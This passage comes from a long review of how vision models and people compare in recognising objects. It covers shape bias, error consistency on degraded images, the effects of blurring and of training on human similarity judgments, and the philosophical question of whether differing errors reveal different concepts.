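2. Have Imagen remove the noise, guided by the text "A bad photo of a dog".
3. Measure how far the result is from the test image.
4. Do the same for the other fifteen categories and for many amounts of noise, and choose the category with the smallest average distance.

If $x$ is the test image and $\tilde{x}(x_t, y)$ is Imagen's reconstruction for category $y$ after an amount of noise $t$, the choice is the category that minimises:

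$$\text{average over } t \text{ of } \; e^{-7t}\,\lVert x - \tilde{x}(x_t, y)\rVert^2$$

The factor $e^{-7t}$ gives more weight to reconstructions from lightly noised images. The method relies on the right description helping Imagen restore the picture more than a wrong one does.

Imagen had a shape bias of 0.99, slightly above the human 0.96. Its error consistency with people was 0.31, the highest any model had reached on the model-vs-human benchmark. One possible reason was its generative training. A classifier can often identify an object from a patch of texture, whereas a generator has to produce a whole, coherent object. If so, the result would matter for theories of human vision, since researchers have long debated whether the brain recognises things partly by inferring what could have produced the image.

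Jaini and colleagues suspected that the preference for shape in Imagen and Stable Diffusion came from learning to remove noise. Both are diffusion models, which learn to generate pictures this way, and noise hides fine texture before it hides overall form. To test this, the researchers trained a ResNet-50 on photographs with the same kind of noise and added noise to the test images as well. The network's shape bias rose from 0.21 to 0.78, reproducing much of Imagen's preference for shape. But its accuracy fell from 0.56 to 0.43, and its error consistency with people fell from 0.21 to 0.18.

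### Blurring images for an unchanged network

Wolff and colleagues noticed that the part of Imagen used in these tests works on images of only 64 by 64 pixels, so every test image first had to be shrunk to that size. Shrinking an image from 224 to 64 pixels acts as a low-pass filter, removing any pattern that repeats more often than about every 7 pixels of the original. This filtering, rather than generative training, might explain Imagen's results.

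They tested this on OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a dual encoder trained on about two billion captioned images. They changed only the test images, not the model's weights. One version shrank each image to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarged it again. Another applied a Gaussian blur, which worked best at a standard deviation of 2.5 pixels. At that setting, a pattern that repeats every 7 pixels keeps about 8% of its contrast, and one that repeats every 20 pixels keeps about 73%. The human answers came from people who had seen the images without this extra blur.

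| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Stable Diffusion | 0.26 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Parti | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| ViT-22B | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| OpenCLIP, original images | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| OpenCLIP, images shrunk to 64 × 64 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
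| OpenCLIP, learned filter | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

Blurring the images closed about 60% of the gap between OpenCLIP's error consistency with people and people's error consistency with each other. It also brought OpenCLIP's shape bias and accuracy to the human level. Error consistency rose on every type of degradation in the benchmark, and nearly all the other networks that Wolff and colleagues tried also improved. Removing coarse patterns instead of fine ones drastically lowered accuracy and gave low error consistency, so removing information was not enough by itself.

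This is a much larger gain than Jang and Tong got by training on blurred images, which left error consistency below 0.2. Training on blur helps a network cope with blurred images, so it may recognize some that people get wrong. Blurring only the test images removes detail the network relied on, which can make its errors more like people's.

ViT-22B's results suggested that shape bias is a poor predictor of agreement with people. Parti's results are clearer evidence, since it has a shape bias of 0.92 but the lowest error consistency in the table. When Wolff and colleagues increased the blur, shape bias kept rising, while error consistency peaked and then fell.

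Shape bias rises steadily because strong blur removes the texture from a cue-conflict image, and the network can then hardly give a texture answer. Without retraining, a ResNet-101 reached a shape bias of 0.80 with a blur of 3 pixels, slightly more than Jaini and colleagues had achieved by retraining a ResNet-50 on noise. People saw the images only briefly, so lost texture may also account for part of their score of 0.96.

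### Does generative training still matter?

Wolff and colleagues conclude that generative training may not be necessary for human-like errors, and their results support this, since an ordinary network overtook Imagen in error consistency. However, shrinking the images does not explain the shape bias of other image generators. Stable Diffusion received images of 512 by 512 pixels and Parti received images of 256 by 256, yet both had a shape bias above 0.9. Both also did better than Imagen on images that contained only fine detail, so that detail evidently reached them. Their error consistency was unremarkable, so low resolution remains a good explanation for Imagen's lead on that measure.

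*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* tested the effect of the training goal more directly. It used a single network design that can learn simultaneously to classify images and to tell realistic images from unrealistic ones (the generative goal). A setting called $\alpha$ controls the balance, from 0 for pure classification to 1 for pure generative training, and the experiment covered eleven values.

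Shape bias rose steadily with $\alpha$, to nearly 0.7 in the best mixed networks. Error consistency with people was highest near an even mixture. Every version trained on the same data and received images compressed the same way, so a difference in resolution cannot explain the pattern. The training goal therefore has some effect of its own, though none of these networks reached the error consistency of Imagen or Stable Diffusion.

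### Comparing the blur with human eyesight

Wolff and colleagues argue that the blur works because it resembles what human vision does to a briefly shown image. Vision scientists measure this with gratings, patterns of light and dark stripes. They lower a grating's contrast until a person can barely see it, and define sensitivity as 1 divided by that contrast. The contrast sensitivity function gives a person's sensitivity at each spatial frequency.

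With plenty of time, people are most sensitive to stripes of medium width and less sensitive to wider or finer ones. When a pattern flickers quickly, the peak moves towards wider stripes. An image that appears suddenly and vanishes 200 milliseconds later contains a mixture of slow and fast changes, so Wolff and colleagues had to combine the sensitivities for all of them. If $S(f, w)$ is the sensitivity to a grating of spatial frequency $f$ that flickers at rate $w$, the sensitivity for an exposure of $T$ seconds is:

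$$S_T(f) = \sqrt{\int S(f, w)^2 \; T^2 \, \text{sinc}^2(\pi w T) \; dw}$$

The sinc term measures how much each flicker rate contributes to an exposure of that length. Wolff and colleagues took $S(f, w)$ from a 1979 model of human sensitivity, set $T$ to 0.2, and allowed for the size of the images on the participants' screen. The Gaussian blur that best matched the resulting curve had a width of about 2.5 pixels, the same width that had given the highest error consistency.

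The match is closest at coarse frequencies, which Wolff and colleagues weighted much more heavily because photographs have most of their energy there. A poor fit at fine frequencies therefore made little difference. The result was more persuasive when they used the human curve itself as the filter. OpenCLIP's error consistency was then 0.365, practically the same as with the best blur, although nobody had adjusted the curve to suit the benchmark. The 2.5-pixel blur, by contrast, was the best of several widths tried on the same images.

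Wolff and colleagues also had a program learn a filter from scratch. The filter multiplied each spatial frequency in the image by a number, which the program adjusted to bring OpenCLIP's right and wrong answers closer to an ideal pattern of agreement with people. The learned filter kept mainly low frequencies, and its output looked the same as the Gaussian blur's.

The learned filter is weaker evidence that fine detail harms agreement than the improvement with ordinary blur is. The filter had 12,544 adjustable numbers, and the benchmark has fewer than 12,000 images. Wolff and colleagues trained on all of those images and kept none for testing, so the score of 0.38 may be partly due to overfitting. They limited overfitting by smoothing the filter and penalising large values. But the penalty pushes every number towards zero, and it would first remove the frequencies that the network needed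 least, which may well be the fine ones. The filter is therefore consistent with fine detail being either harmful to agreement or merely unhelpful.

The explanation also assumes that networks have contrast sensitivity like that of people with unlimited viewing time, which is uncertain. Wolff and colleagues cite studies that found this, and suggest that the filter adjusts for the shorter exposure. But *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics* (2025) compared large vision models with the human curve using faint patterns, and none of the models followed it. Even if networks do have the human curve for long viewing, adding the whole curve for short viewing would count some losses twice. The filter improves agreement either way, but perhaps not by reproducing human eyesight as closely as the matching widths suggest.

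### Why accuracy and agreement conflict

The blur that gave the best agreement with people lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy from 0.78 to 0.72. Some conflict between agreement and accuracy is unavoidable, because a network that makes no mistakes cannot share any with people. Wolff and colleagues calculated the highest possible error consistency on the benchmark, given people's answers.

Suppose a network has accuracy $p$, a person has accuracy $q$, and both are right on a share $r$ of the images. Error consistency can then be written as:

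$$\kappa = \frac{2(r - pq)}{p + q - 2pq}$$

In the earlier example of a person with 80% accuracy and a network with 70%, both were right on 61% of the images, which again gives 0.26. Once the network's accuracy is fixed, only $r$ can change. The best strategy is roughly to be right on the images that most people get right and wrong on the rest. Wolff and colleagues found the best set of images to get right for every possible number of right answers. They repeated this for each condition and averaged the results as the benchmark does.

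The highest possible error consistency was 0.674, at an accuracy of 0.67. Above that accuracy, the maximum possible consistency falls, reaching 0 at perfect accuracy. The 0.674 peak is well above the 0.43 that people reach with each other because an ideal network would follow the common pattern in people's answers and avoid their individual mistakes. Blurred OpenCLIP is close to the human average but far from this peak.

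Lower accuracy alone does not explain why blurring makes the network's errors more like people's. Standard CLIP has almost the same accuracy as blurred OpenCLIP, but its error consistency with people is only 0.28, so blurred OpenCLIP must fail on more of the images that people fail on.

A blur that makes a network a better model of human vision also makes it worse at classifying images.

### The range of detail that people and networks use

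Masking detail with noise is another way to find out which detail an observer relies on. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) added noise to faint greyscale photographs, one narrow range of spatial frequencies at a time. They tested seven ranges, each one octave wide (the highest frequency was double the lowest), and measured how much noise was needed in each to reduce accuracy to 50%. If a little noise is enough, the observer must depend on patterns of about that fineness.

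The 14 people depended on a range of spatial frequencies one octave wide, about the same as people use to read letters. The ranges for the 76 networks were wider, from 2.3 octaves for a vision transformer to about 6 octaves for a ResNet-50 with adversarial training. Noise that was too coarse or too fine to affect people could therefore still cause the networks to make errors.

Networks with narrower ranges tended to have a higher shape bias. The width of the range accounted for 29% of the variation in shape bias between networks, and adding its centre and the network's overall sensitivity to noise raised this to 51%. This is only a correlation. Adversarial training does not fit it well, because it can raise shape bias but made the range even wider.

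Wolff and colleagues see their result as consistent with these findings, because the blur also narrows the range of detail available to a network. But the ranges do not match. People in the masking experiment relied mostly on patterns that repeat 28 to 56 times across the image, or every 4 to 8 pixels. The 2.5-pixel blur that makes OpenCLIP most human-like leaves these patterns with at most 15% of their contrast.

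Viewing time could explain the mismatch. Subramanian and colleagues let people look for as long as they liked, while the model-vs-human benchmark showed images for 200 milliseconds. Their participants were also online, where it is hard to control how large an image appears in the field of view. The method could matter too, because people's results differ depending on whether frequencies are covered with noise or filtered out. No experiment has yet run both methods at both viewing times to separate these explanations.

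A network that relies on the same frequencies as people may still use them differently. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained CNNs to rely on chosen frequencies. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled the positions of all patterns outside the chosen range, so that only patterns within it still showed the object. One version of the training favoured the human range from the masking experiment, others favoured low frequencies, and another favoured both.

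The networks shifted towards the chosen frequencies, but their internal responses to photographs became hardly more similar to human brain activity, apart from modest gains in two visual areas after strong training on low frequencies. Networks trained directly to match brain activity became much more similar to it, although the frequencies they used shifted only slightly. Shao and colleagues suggest that frequency training teaches a network where to look for information but not what to extract. They changed the training images and measured brain similarity, so their results do not contradict the gain in error consistency from blurring test images. But the results make it less likely that matching the frequencies is enough to make a network process images as people do.

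### What longer viewing would reveal

The gain from blurring has two possible explanations. People and OpenCLIP may use much the same concepts, with people receiving less detail. Or OpenCLIP's concepts may depend more on texture than ours do, and blurring hides this difference by removing the texture. The network's concepts presumably did not change, since its weights stayed the same, but we cannot tell from the scores on blurred images which explanation is right.

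Giving people more time to look at each image would help distinguish the two explanations. If the first is right, people who can take in the fine detail should make errors more like the network's on sharp images, and if the second is right, their errors should still differ. Wolff and colleagues did not try this, for practical reasons. People with more time make few errors on the benchmark, and many of those are lapses of attention or wrong clicks. They also move their eyes, which makes the task less like a single glance.

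*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) varied the viewing time, using computer-generated objects without backgrounds. Observers chose between two names for each object. People recognised 98.9% of the rotated objects with unlimited time, 88.4% after 150 milliseconds and 69.8% after 40 milliseconds. Five image-only networks averaged 67.1%, about the same as people who had 40 milliseconds. But the networks' errors were more like each other's than like those people's. The networks may have made similar errors partly because of the choice of images, since nearly half of the rotated views were ones that another network had got wrong.

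Some of the differences may be because people received less detail. After 40 milliseconds, people had trouble telling a jellyfish from a lampshade, which has a similar shape and colour, while the networks could use the fine pattern on the jellyfish. Other errors are harder to explain this way. The networks took a stretcher for a matchstick, probably because its legs look like matchsticks. The sharp image also contained the stretcher's overall structure, so the networks had the information that people used but gave more weight to the legs. Ollikka and colleagues did not test the networks on blurred images, which would show whether the networks can recognise the stretcher from its overall structure once its legs are less distinct.

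## Training networks on human similarity judgments

The tests described so far mostly measure whether an observer can identify what an image shows. Two observers could name every dog, fish and sofa correctly and still differ about how these things are related. One might group dogs with fish because both are animals, while the other groups dogs with sofas because both are often brown and indoors. This difference matters because concepts also support inferences, and an observer can infer more about what a fish needs from knowing about dogs than from knowing about sofas.

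Cognitive scientists study human similarity judgments with the odd-one-out task. A person looks at three pictures and picks the one least like the other two, which implies that the remaining two are the most similar pair. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision networks pick the cat, apparently because the networks rely more on background colour and texture.

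The largest collection of human answers comes from THINGS, a database of 1,854 kinds of object. The collection now has 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people, based on one picture of each object. Some sets of three, such as a knife, a table and a candelabra, have no obvious odd one out, so no network could match every person. To measure how much people vary, the collection includes 25 answers to each of 1,000 sets. An observer who always gave the most common answer would match an individual person about 67% of the time, which is the ceiling for a network. Guessing would score 33%.

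### How a network picks the odd one out

A network can do this task without further training. Its later layers turn each image into a long list of numbers, called a representation. If $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the representations of two images, their similarity is:

$$S_{ij} = \frac{x_i \cdot x_j}{\lVert x_i \rVert \, \lVert x_j \rVert}$$

The odd one out is the image that isn't in the most similar pair. If the similarity were 0.6 for fox and starfish, 0.5 for fox and cat, and 0.3 for cat and starfish, the odd one out would be the cat.

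Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, tested a wide variety of networks this way. Accuracy on ImageNet barely correlated with agreement with people (the correlation was 0.099). This makes sense because the standard training penalty depends only on the probability of the right label, so mistaking a dog for a wolf is penalized no more than mistaking it for a truck.

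The size and design of a network had essentially no effect on how closely it matched human similarity judgments. Different designs with the same training goal scored about the same, while versions of ResNet-50 with different training goals differed substantially. Networks trained on captioned images or on very large, varied collections did best. Networks trained on ecoset, a dataset intended to make networks more human-like, did worse than those trained on ImageNet.

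Muttenthaler and colleagues then tested whether the networks contained the right information but weighted it wrongly. They left each network unchanged and used some of the human answers to fit a linear transformation, which can stretch, shrink and mix the numbers in a representation. On objects left out of the fitting, the networks with the most training data matched people 60% to 61.5% of the time, about four fifths of the way from guessing to the ceiling. The transformation also improved agreement with two other groups of people, who had arranged pictures on a screen so that similar things were close together.

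The datasets of captioned images ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, but the networks trained on them scored nearly the same. The researchers therefore doubted that more data would close the remaining gap.

Agreement also depended on the concept. Muttenthaler and colleagues sorted the sets of three by the property that made two of the objects alike, using 45 properties derived from the human answers. The networks matched people well on food and animals but poorly on sports equipment and royal objects. Networks trained on ImageNet did worst on these weak concepts, with many errors even where people were likely to agree strongly. Networks trained on captions made almost none of those errors, so at least part of the gap came from the training data.

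### Extending human judgments to a million images

The obvious next step is to train the whole network on the human answers. But 1,854 pictures are too few, and a large network soon overfits them and loses other abilities. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) had therefore kept to a linear transformation. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, found a way to change the network itself, which they published in *Nature*. It has three steps:

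1. **Fit a teacher to people.** The teacher is a large version of SigLIP with its weights frozen. The researchers fitted a linear transformation of its representations to the THINGS answers, with a penalty that discourages changes to which images are close neighbours. This raised its agreement with people from 44.2% to 61.7%.
2. **Extend the judgments.** The researchers applied the teacher to about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs and sorted them into 500 clusters of similar images. They then drew ten million sets of three, each with two images from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's judgments. They call the result AligNet.
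3. **Adjust other networks.** Several pretrained networks, the students, then trained to match the teacher's judgments. A penalty kept their weights close to the original values.

The teacher's judgments are probabilities, which preserve information about close calls. Leaving out a scaling factor, the probability that images $i$ and $j$ are the most similar pair is:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{e^{S_{12}} + e^{S_{13}} + e^{S_{23}}}$$

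(Here $S_{ij}$ is $x_i \cdot x_j$.) If $q_{ij}$ is the student's probability for the same pair, training reduces the sum of $p_{ij} \log (p_{ij}/q_{ij})$ over the three pairs, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. The teacher had also learned from probabilities, which came from a statistical model of the human answers that estimated how divided people would be over each set. The teacher could therefore learn that the set with the cake, a tapir and a sheep is easier than the one with the candelabra.

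In a longer version of the paper, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) report that networks trained directly on the THINGS answers did worse than AligNet students, which learned from a teacher network, even at predicting THINGS answers.

### Agreement from broad categories to fine distinctions

Random sets of three objects mostly test broad distinctions, such as animal against tool. To test other levels of similarity, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new judgments from 473 people, with five people judging each set. Each set had three images from different categories, three from the same category, or two from one category and one from another.

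The table shows how often each observer picked the majority's answer, in per cent. ViT-L is a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels. The SigLIP model in the table is smaller than the teacher. The last row shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the other four.

| Observer | Three categories | One category | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L, before | 35.5 | 40.8 | 93.7 |
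| ViT-L, after | 68.6 | 59.5 | 94.2 |
| DINOv2, before | 57.4 | 57.7 | 89.7 |
| DINOv2, after | 68.6 | 62.2 | 93.5 |
| SigLIP, before | 46.9 | 53.4 | 82.0 |
| SigLIP, after | 68.5 | 60.9 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.3 | 61.3 | 89.9 |
| One person | 61.9 | 65.9 | 89.2 |

Before training, ViT-L was better than a typical person at telling which two images belonged to the same category, but barely above chance at judging which categories belong together. It had learned the boundaries between categories but little about how people relate them. Training nearly doubled its score on three different categories, and the students ended up at similar levels despite different starting points.

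A network that scores above the human level predicts the typical answer better than one person does, because individuals have quirks. This does not make it better than people at the task, since the right answer is whatever most people chose. Without this training, Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to the level of one person on different categories, and newer models may well do better.

The gains within a single category were smaller, and one student, an earlier version of DINOv2, did not improve there. The other students' gains within categories are surprising, since the THINGS answers contain little information about such fine distinctions.

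Training also brought the networks' uncertainty closer to people's. The researchers measured a network's uncertainty by how evenly it spread its probabilities over the three pairs, and estimated people's uncertainty from their response times. Before training, the two measures were almost unrelated except on sets with two categories. Afterwards, their correlation was about 0.4 for sets with three categories and 0.5 for sets with two, according to the supplement, although the main text gives a range of 0.479 to 0.506 for three categories. Response times are a rough measure of uncertainty, as their correlation with how much people disagreed was only 0.33 to 0.44.

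### New categories and unusual images

The researchers next froze each network and trained a simple classifier on its representations, using one labelled example of each category. AligNet training improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of network and image collection. DINOv2's accuracy at identifying pet breeds rose 2.7-fold.

Human judgments account for only a small, though fairly consistent, part of this improvement. When Muttenthaler and colleagues trained students on a teacher that had never been fitted to human judgments, most of the improvement remained. Fitting the teacher mattered more for agreement with people, since students of the unfitted teacher improved much less on the THINGS answers.

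The results on out-of-distribution images depended on what made the images unusual. The BREEDS tests keep the category but change its members, so a classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then have to recognise poodles. Every student improved on BREEDS. Accuracy also rose by an average of 5.6 points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to get wrong.

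The average gain was only 1.8 points on noisy, blurred and otherwise corrupted photographs, and 1.4 points on sketches, sculptures and other renditions. SigLIP got slightly worse. Muttenthaler and colleagues say that their method gives networks clearer concepts but is not meant to fix errors caused by corruption or artistic style. One of their tables lists figures of 34.3% and 72.3% for corrupted images, but these are not a before-and-after comparison because the lower figure comes from another group's survey.

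The gain may have been small because better-organised categories are of limited use if the earlier layers cannot extract the object from the noise. In one vision transformer, the reorganisation from training on similarity judgments grew stronger towards the later layers. Training on noisy images, by contrast, changed VGG-19 mostly before its last two layers.

### Judgment training compared with shape bias

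Training on human similarity judgments changes which things a network represents as similar, whereas raising shape bias changes which visual evidence it uses to reach an answer. Their effects overlap when a network groups things by surface appearance. Before AligNet training, for example, one vision transformer represented lizards as close to some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background. After training, it represented lizards as closer to other animals. More reliance on shape might also have helped.

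Shape does not capture most of the relations that people use to group objects. Snakes and elephants are both animals, though a snake looks more like a hose, and cars and aeroplanes are both vehicles, though their outlines differ. A network with perfect shape bias could still group snakes with hoses, and a network that learned to group snakes with elephants could still recognise snakes by their scales.

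The evidence for raising shape bias and for training on human similarity judgments is also hard to compare, because the studies measured different things. Raising shape bias did little to increase networks' agreement with human errors. Training on similarity judgments greatly increased agreement with human similarity judgments, but this was in effect what the networks were trained to do. No study seems to have measured shape bias, or error consistency on degraded images, before and after such training.

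The closest test to recognising degraded images is one by Muttenthaler and colleagues, which compared networks with people's judgments of which small, distorted image patches looked alike. AligNet training changed the networks' agreement with people by less than two percentage points. However, the test used the networks' early layers, which the training affected least, and did not involve recognising objects.

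Indirect evidence suggests that shape bias could move either way:

- *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) reports that CLIP's shape bias weakened after ordinary further training on ImageNet, but not when that training kept matching images with text. AligNet also uses ImageNet photographs, so it might weaken shape bias as a side effect.
- *Learning Human-Aligned Representations with Contrastive Learning and Generative Similarity* (2024) trained networks on similarities between four-sided shapes. People find the odd shape more easily when the others are regular, like squares, while other primates show no such pattern. Only the network trained on similarities showed the human pattern. Those similarities came from a mathematical model of how the shapes are generated, not from human judgments.

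The missing experiment is to run the AligNet networks on the model-vs-human benchmark. This would be fairly easy, since both are public and it would need no new human data. The experiment should include student networks trained from a teacher that was not fitted to human judgments, to separate the effect of those judgments from the effect of further training.

### Copying answers or learning how people reach them

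A network fitted to human judgments might reproduce the answers without reaching them as people do. When people compare three pictures, the third can change which features of the other two matter, but AligNet networks assign two pictures the same similarity whatever the third is. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) found that letting context change the weight of each feature substantially improved predictions of human choices, so the original networks missed part of how people make these choices.

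Training on one task can also produce agreement with people that does not extend to other tasks. *Testing the Limits of Fine-Tuning for Improving Visual Cognition* (2025) trained vision-language models on questions about the physics of block towers. The models' agreement with people (kappa) was 0.17 on the same task, 0.10 on towers that looked different, and 0.01 on a task about cause and effect. The study used physically correct answers for training, not human ones, so it is only loosely comparable to training on human similarity judgments.

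The main reply is that AligNet training also raised the students' agreement with people on images and tasks that were not part of the training, which memorising answers could not have done. For example, the correlation between SigLIP's representations and people's arrangement of 118 pictures by similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.75.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also looked for pairs of images whose similarity scores differed most between a student of the fitted teacher and a student of the unfitted one. They asked 49 people to ignore superficial features and rate how similar the contents of 200 such pairs were. The ratings correlated at 0.64 with the scores from the fitted teacher's student and at −0.12 with those from the unfitted teacher's student. Both images in each pair came from the same category, so the fitted teacher's student had learned more than which broad categories go together.

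This transfer makes simple copying unlikely, but most of these tasks still involve judging how similar things are. A network that has learned which things people find similar could do well on all of them, however people arrive at their judgments. The improvement on BREEDS is stronger evidence, because recognising a poodle as a dog after learning from Dalmatians is a different task. A vision transformer trained from random weights on AligNet alone did almost as well on these tests as the pretrained students. But when given one labelled example of each ImageNet category, it reached only about 27% accuracy, compared with 56% for a SigLIP network of the same size. Knowing how categories relate evidently helps a network extend a category to new members, but it is a poor substitute for learning what the objects look like.

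## Do different errors show different concepts?

Networks now match or beat people on many degraded images, but they still tend to fail on different ones. It is tempting to infer that their concepts differ from ours. The full argument would be:

1. People and a network agree about what clear images show.
2. They disagree about degraded images.
3. What an observer counts as a member of a kind shows which concept of that kind the observer has.
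4. Therefore, the network's concepts differ from people's.

Agreement on clear images proves little by itself, because different ways of sorting can give the same answers there. Degraded images can separate them.

People and models disagree about degraded images, but people also disagree with each other. Their average error consistency with one another on the model-vs-human benchmark is only 0.43. If every such disagreement revealed a different concept, most people would have different concepts of a dog. So only disagreement beyond the normal human amount could support the claim that models have different concepts from people, and gaps in accuracy account for some of that excess.

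The step from sorting to concepts is the weakest. In Ollikka and colleagues' experiment with rotated objects, people made far more mistakes when they saw an image for 40 milliseconds than when they had unlimited time, though their concepts of a jellyfish and a lampshade presumably stayed the same. An answer depends on the observer's concept and on everything that happens between the image and the answer.

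### Five explanations for the same mistake

Suppose a person recognizes the dog in a noisy photograph, but a network labels it a bear. The table lists five possible explanations, with a result that would support each.

| Explanation | Supporting result |
|---|---|
| Different input: the person and the network receive different detail | Their errors converge when both receive the same detail |
| Different experience: one of them has met many more images like this | The network's errors become human-like after practice with such images |
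| Forced answers: the network must pick from a fixed list | Their errors converge when people must use the same list, or when the network can answer freely |
| Processing time: the person can take a second look | People make the network's errors when they get only a masked glimpse |
| Different standard: the two count different things as dogs | Their errors still differ after all these adjustments, and also on clear images that pit one standard against the other |

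Some of these results already exist. Blurring the test images made OpenCLIP's errors much more like people's, which supports the input explanation for that network. Training VGG-19 on noise made its difficulty with individual images more like people's, which suggests that experience also matters. Processing time seems to explain less, since the networks' errors on rotated objects differed even from those of people who had only 40 milliseconds. No study seems to have made all the adjustments at once.

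Converging errors are also ambiguous. Training on noisy images alters the network's weights, so it may change the network's concept rather than show that the concept was already human-like. Blurring may only hide a difference in how people and networks use texture. A difference that remains on sharp images is therefore more informative. On cue-conflict images, a standard ResNet-50 classified mostly by texture even when the complete outline of a cat was visible, although these images were as unfamiliar to it as degraded ones.

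### Performance and competence

Psychologists who study infants and animals have long had to separate explanations of this kind. Their main tool is the distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when a test calls on that knowledge. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that people who compare humans with machines should use the same distinction. Fluent English speakers sometimes say "swimmed" or get lost in a sentence with several nested clauses, even though they know the grammar. Someone who speaks only English, however, fails to understand Mandarin because they don't know the language.

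Allowing for limits on performance can reveal an ability. Babies drop their toys without seeming to take gravity into account, but they also have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed them objects that seemed to float, the babies stared longer than they did at objects resting on a surface, as if surprised.

The same approach can confirm a difference. A chimpanzee might fail to learn English only because it has the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar.

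Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people the machines' limits, or giving each a version of the task that suits it. Elsayed and colleagues, for example, placed a model of the human retina in front of several CNNs and altered a picture of a cat until the CNNs classified it as a dog. The alterations that survived the retina model also looked doglike to people, and people who saw the picture briefly classified it as a dog.

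Firestone cites judging whether two shapes are the same as a task where the difference remains after such adjustments. Kim, Ricci and Serre trained nine CNNs on this task, and all stayed at or near chance. On one problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Neither human limits nor different answer options can explain this gap, because people did better and both groups chose between the same two answers.

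Even this difference may be narrower than it looks. Funke and colleagues argue in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that networks may not need feedback for visual reasoning of this kind, and Firestone acknowledges that they found a solution, though an inefficient, brute-force one. The lasting difference may be how much training the networks need.

Firestone's example of CNNs trained on repainted photographs is less convincing. These networks came to classify by shape, and Firestone takes this to show that they could always have done so if their environment had called for it. But retraining changed their weights, so the result shows only that they could learn to classify by shape. A better sign of existing competence is that a simple classifier could identify the shape in most cue-conflict images from AlexNet's unchanged features.

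A defender of networks could also abuse the distinction by blaming every failure on performance. A constraint should count as a performance limit only if it lies outside the knowledge in question, as a baby's weak grip lies outside its knowledge of gravity, and the system succeeds once the constraint is gone. Hu and Frank found such constraints in language models. They showed that the extra demands of a task can mask a model's abilities, as *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* recounts.

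### Does having a concept require recognising its instances?

A person with poor eyesight may fail to recognise a dog across the street. They still know that dogs are animals and bark, and they can wonder whether the blur they see is a dog. Most of us would say that this person has the concept of a dog.

Some philosophers nevertheless tie concepts closely to recognition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one version of this view, in which the concept of a cat might simply be the ability to tell cats from other things. The argument that different errors show different concepts depends on a premise of this kind.

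In *Having Concepts*, Fodor (2004) attacks the whole approach. In its basic form, having a concept consists in being able to draw certain inferences and, for concepts of observable things, to tell instances from non-instances. Someone with the concept of a tree would infer that a woman who swallowed a tree had swallowed a plant, and could pick out trees. On this view, a colour-blind person plausibly lacks the concept of red.

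Fodor's alternative is that having the concept of a dog means being able to think about dogs as such. "As such" matters because, if dogs are Granny's favourite animals, a person could think about Granny's favourite animals without thinking of them as dogs.

One of Fodor's objections concerns which inferences determine a concept. If all of them do, nobody shares a concept with anyone else, since practically everybody has some odd beliefs about practically everything. If only some do, there must be a principle for choosing them, and Fodor argues that nobody has found one. The premise about sorting has a similar problem. If every sorting decision helps determine a concept, two people who disagree about whether one blurred photograph shows a dog have different concepts of a dog. If only some decisions do, there must be a reason to include those about badly degraded images.

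Fodor had earlier argued against recognitional concepts, which are concepts that rest on an ability to recognise their instances. *The Fodorian Fallacy* (Recanati, 2002) sets out his argument and replies to it. We build complex concepts from simpler ones, so nobody can have the concept of a water tank without the concept of water. Fodor held that anything essential to a simple concept must have a counterpart in the complex concepts that contain it. But people who can recognise water may not be able to recognise water tanks, and those who can do both don't recognise the tanks by recognising water. Fodor concluded that the ability to recognise water is not essential to the concept of water.

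Recanati accepts that being able to recognise water does not make someone able to recognise water tanks, but denies that it needs to. If recognising water is essential to the concept of water, then anyone with the concept of a water tank must have the concept of water, and so must be able to recognise water. This is enough to explain how complex concepts depend on simple ones. The reply seems right, but it answers only one objection to recognitional concepts. *The notion of a recognitional concept and other confusions* (2010) finds Fodor's attacks fallacious but still recommends abandoning the notion. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers now usually treat concepts as mental representations, not abilities.

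The argument from errors faces a problem even if recognitional concepts exist. Recanati has in mind the ability to recognise water "in normal conditions", and seeing through thick fog or without one's glasses doesn't qualify. So failing to recognise a dog under heavy noise would not count against having the concept of a dog.

Normal conditions are harder to define for a network. If they are images like those in its training set, a network that sorts by texture passes easily. But many older networks fail if normal conditions are the ones people live in, which include plenty of blur and shadow.

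How someone sorts things can still be evidence about their concept, even if having the concept is not a matter of sorting. We say the short-sighted person has the concept of a dog partly because glasses correct their mistakes and partly because they reason about dogs as others do. We would hesitate to say the same of someone with good eyesight who took every furry object for a dog in good light.

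### Predictive features that people cannot see

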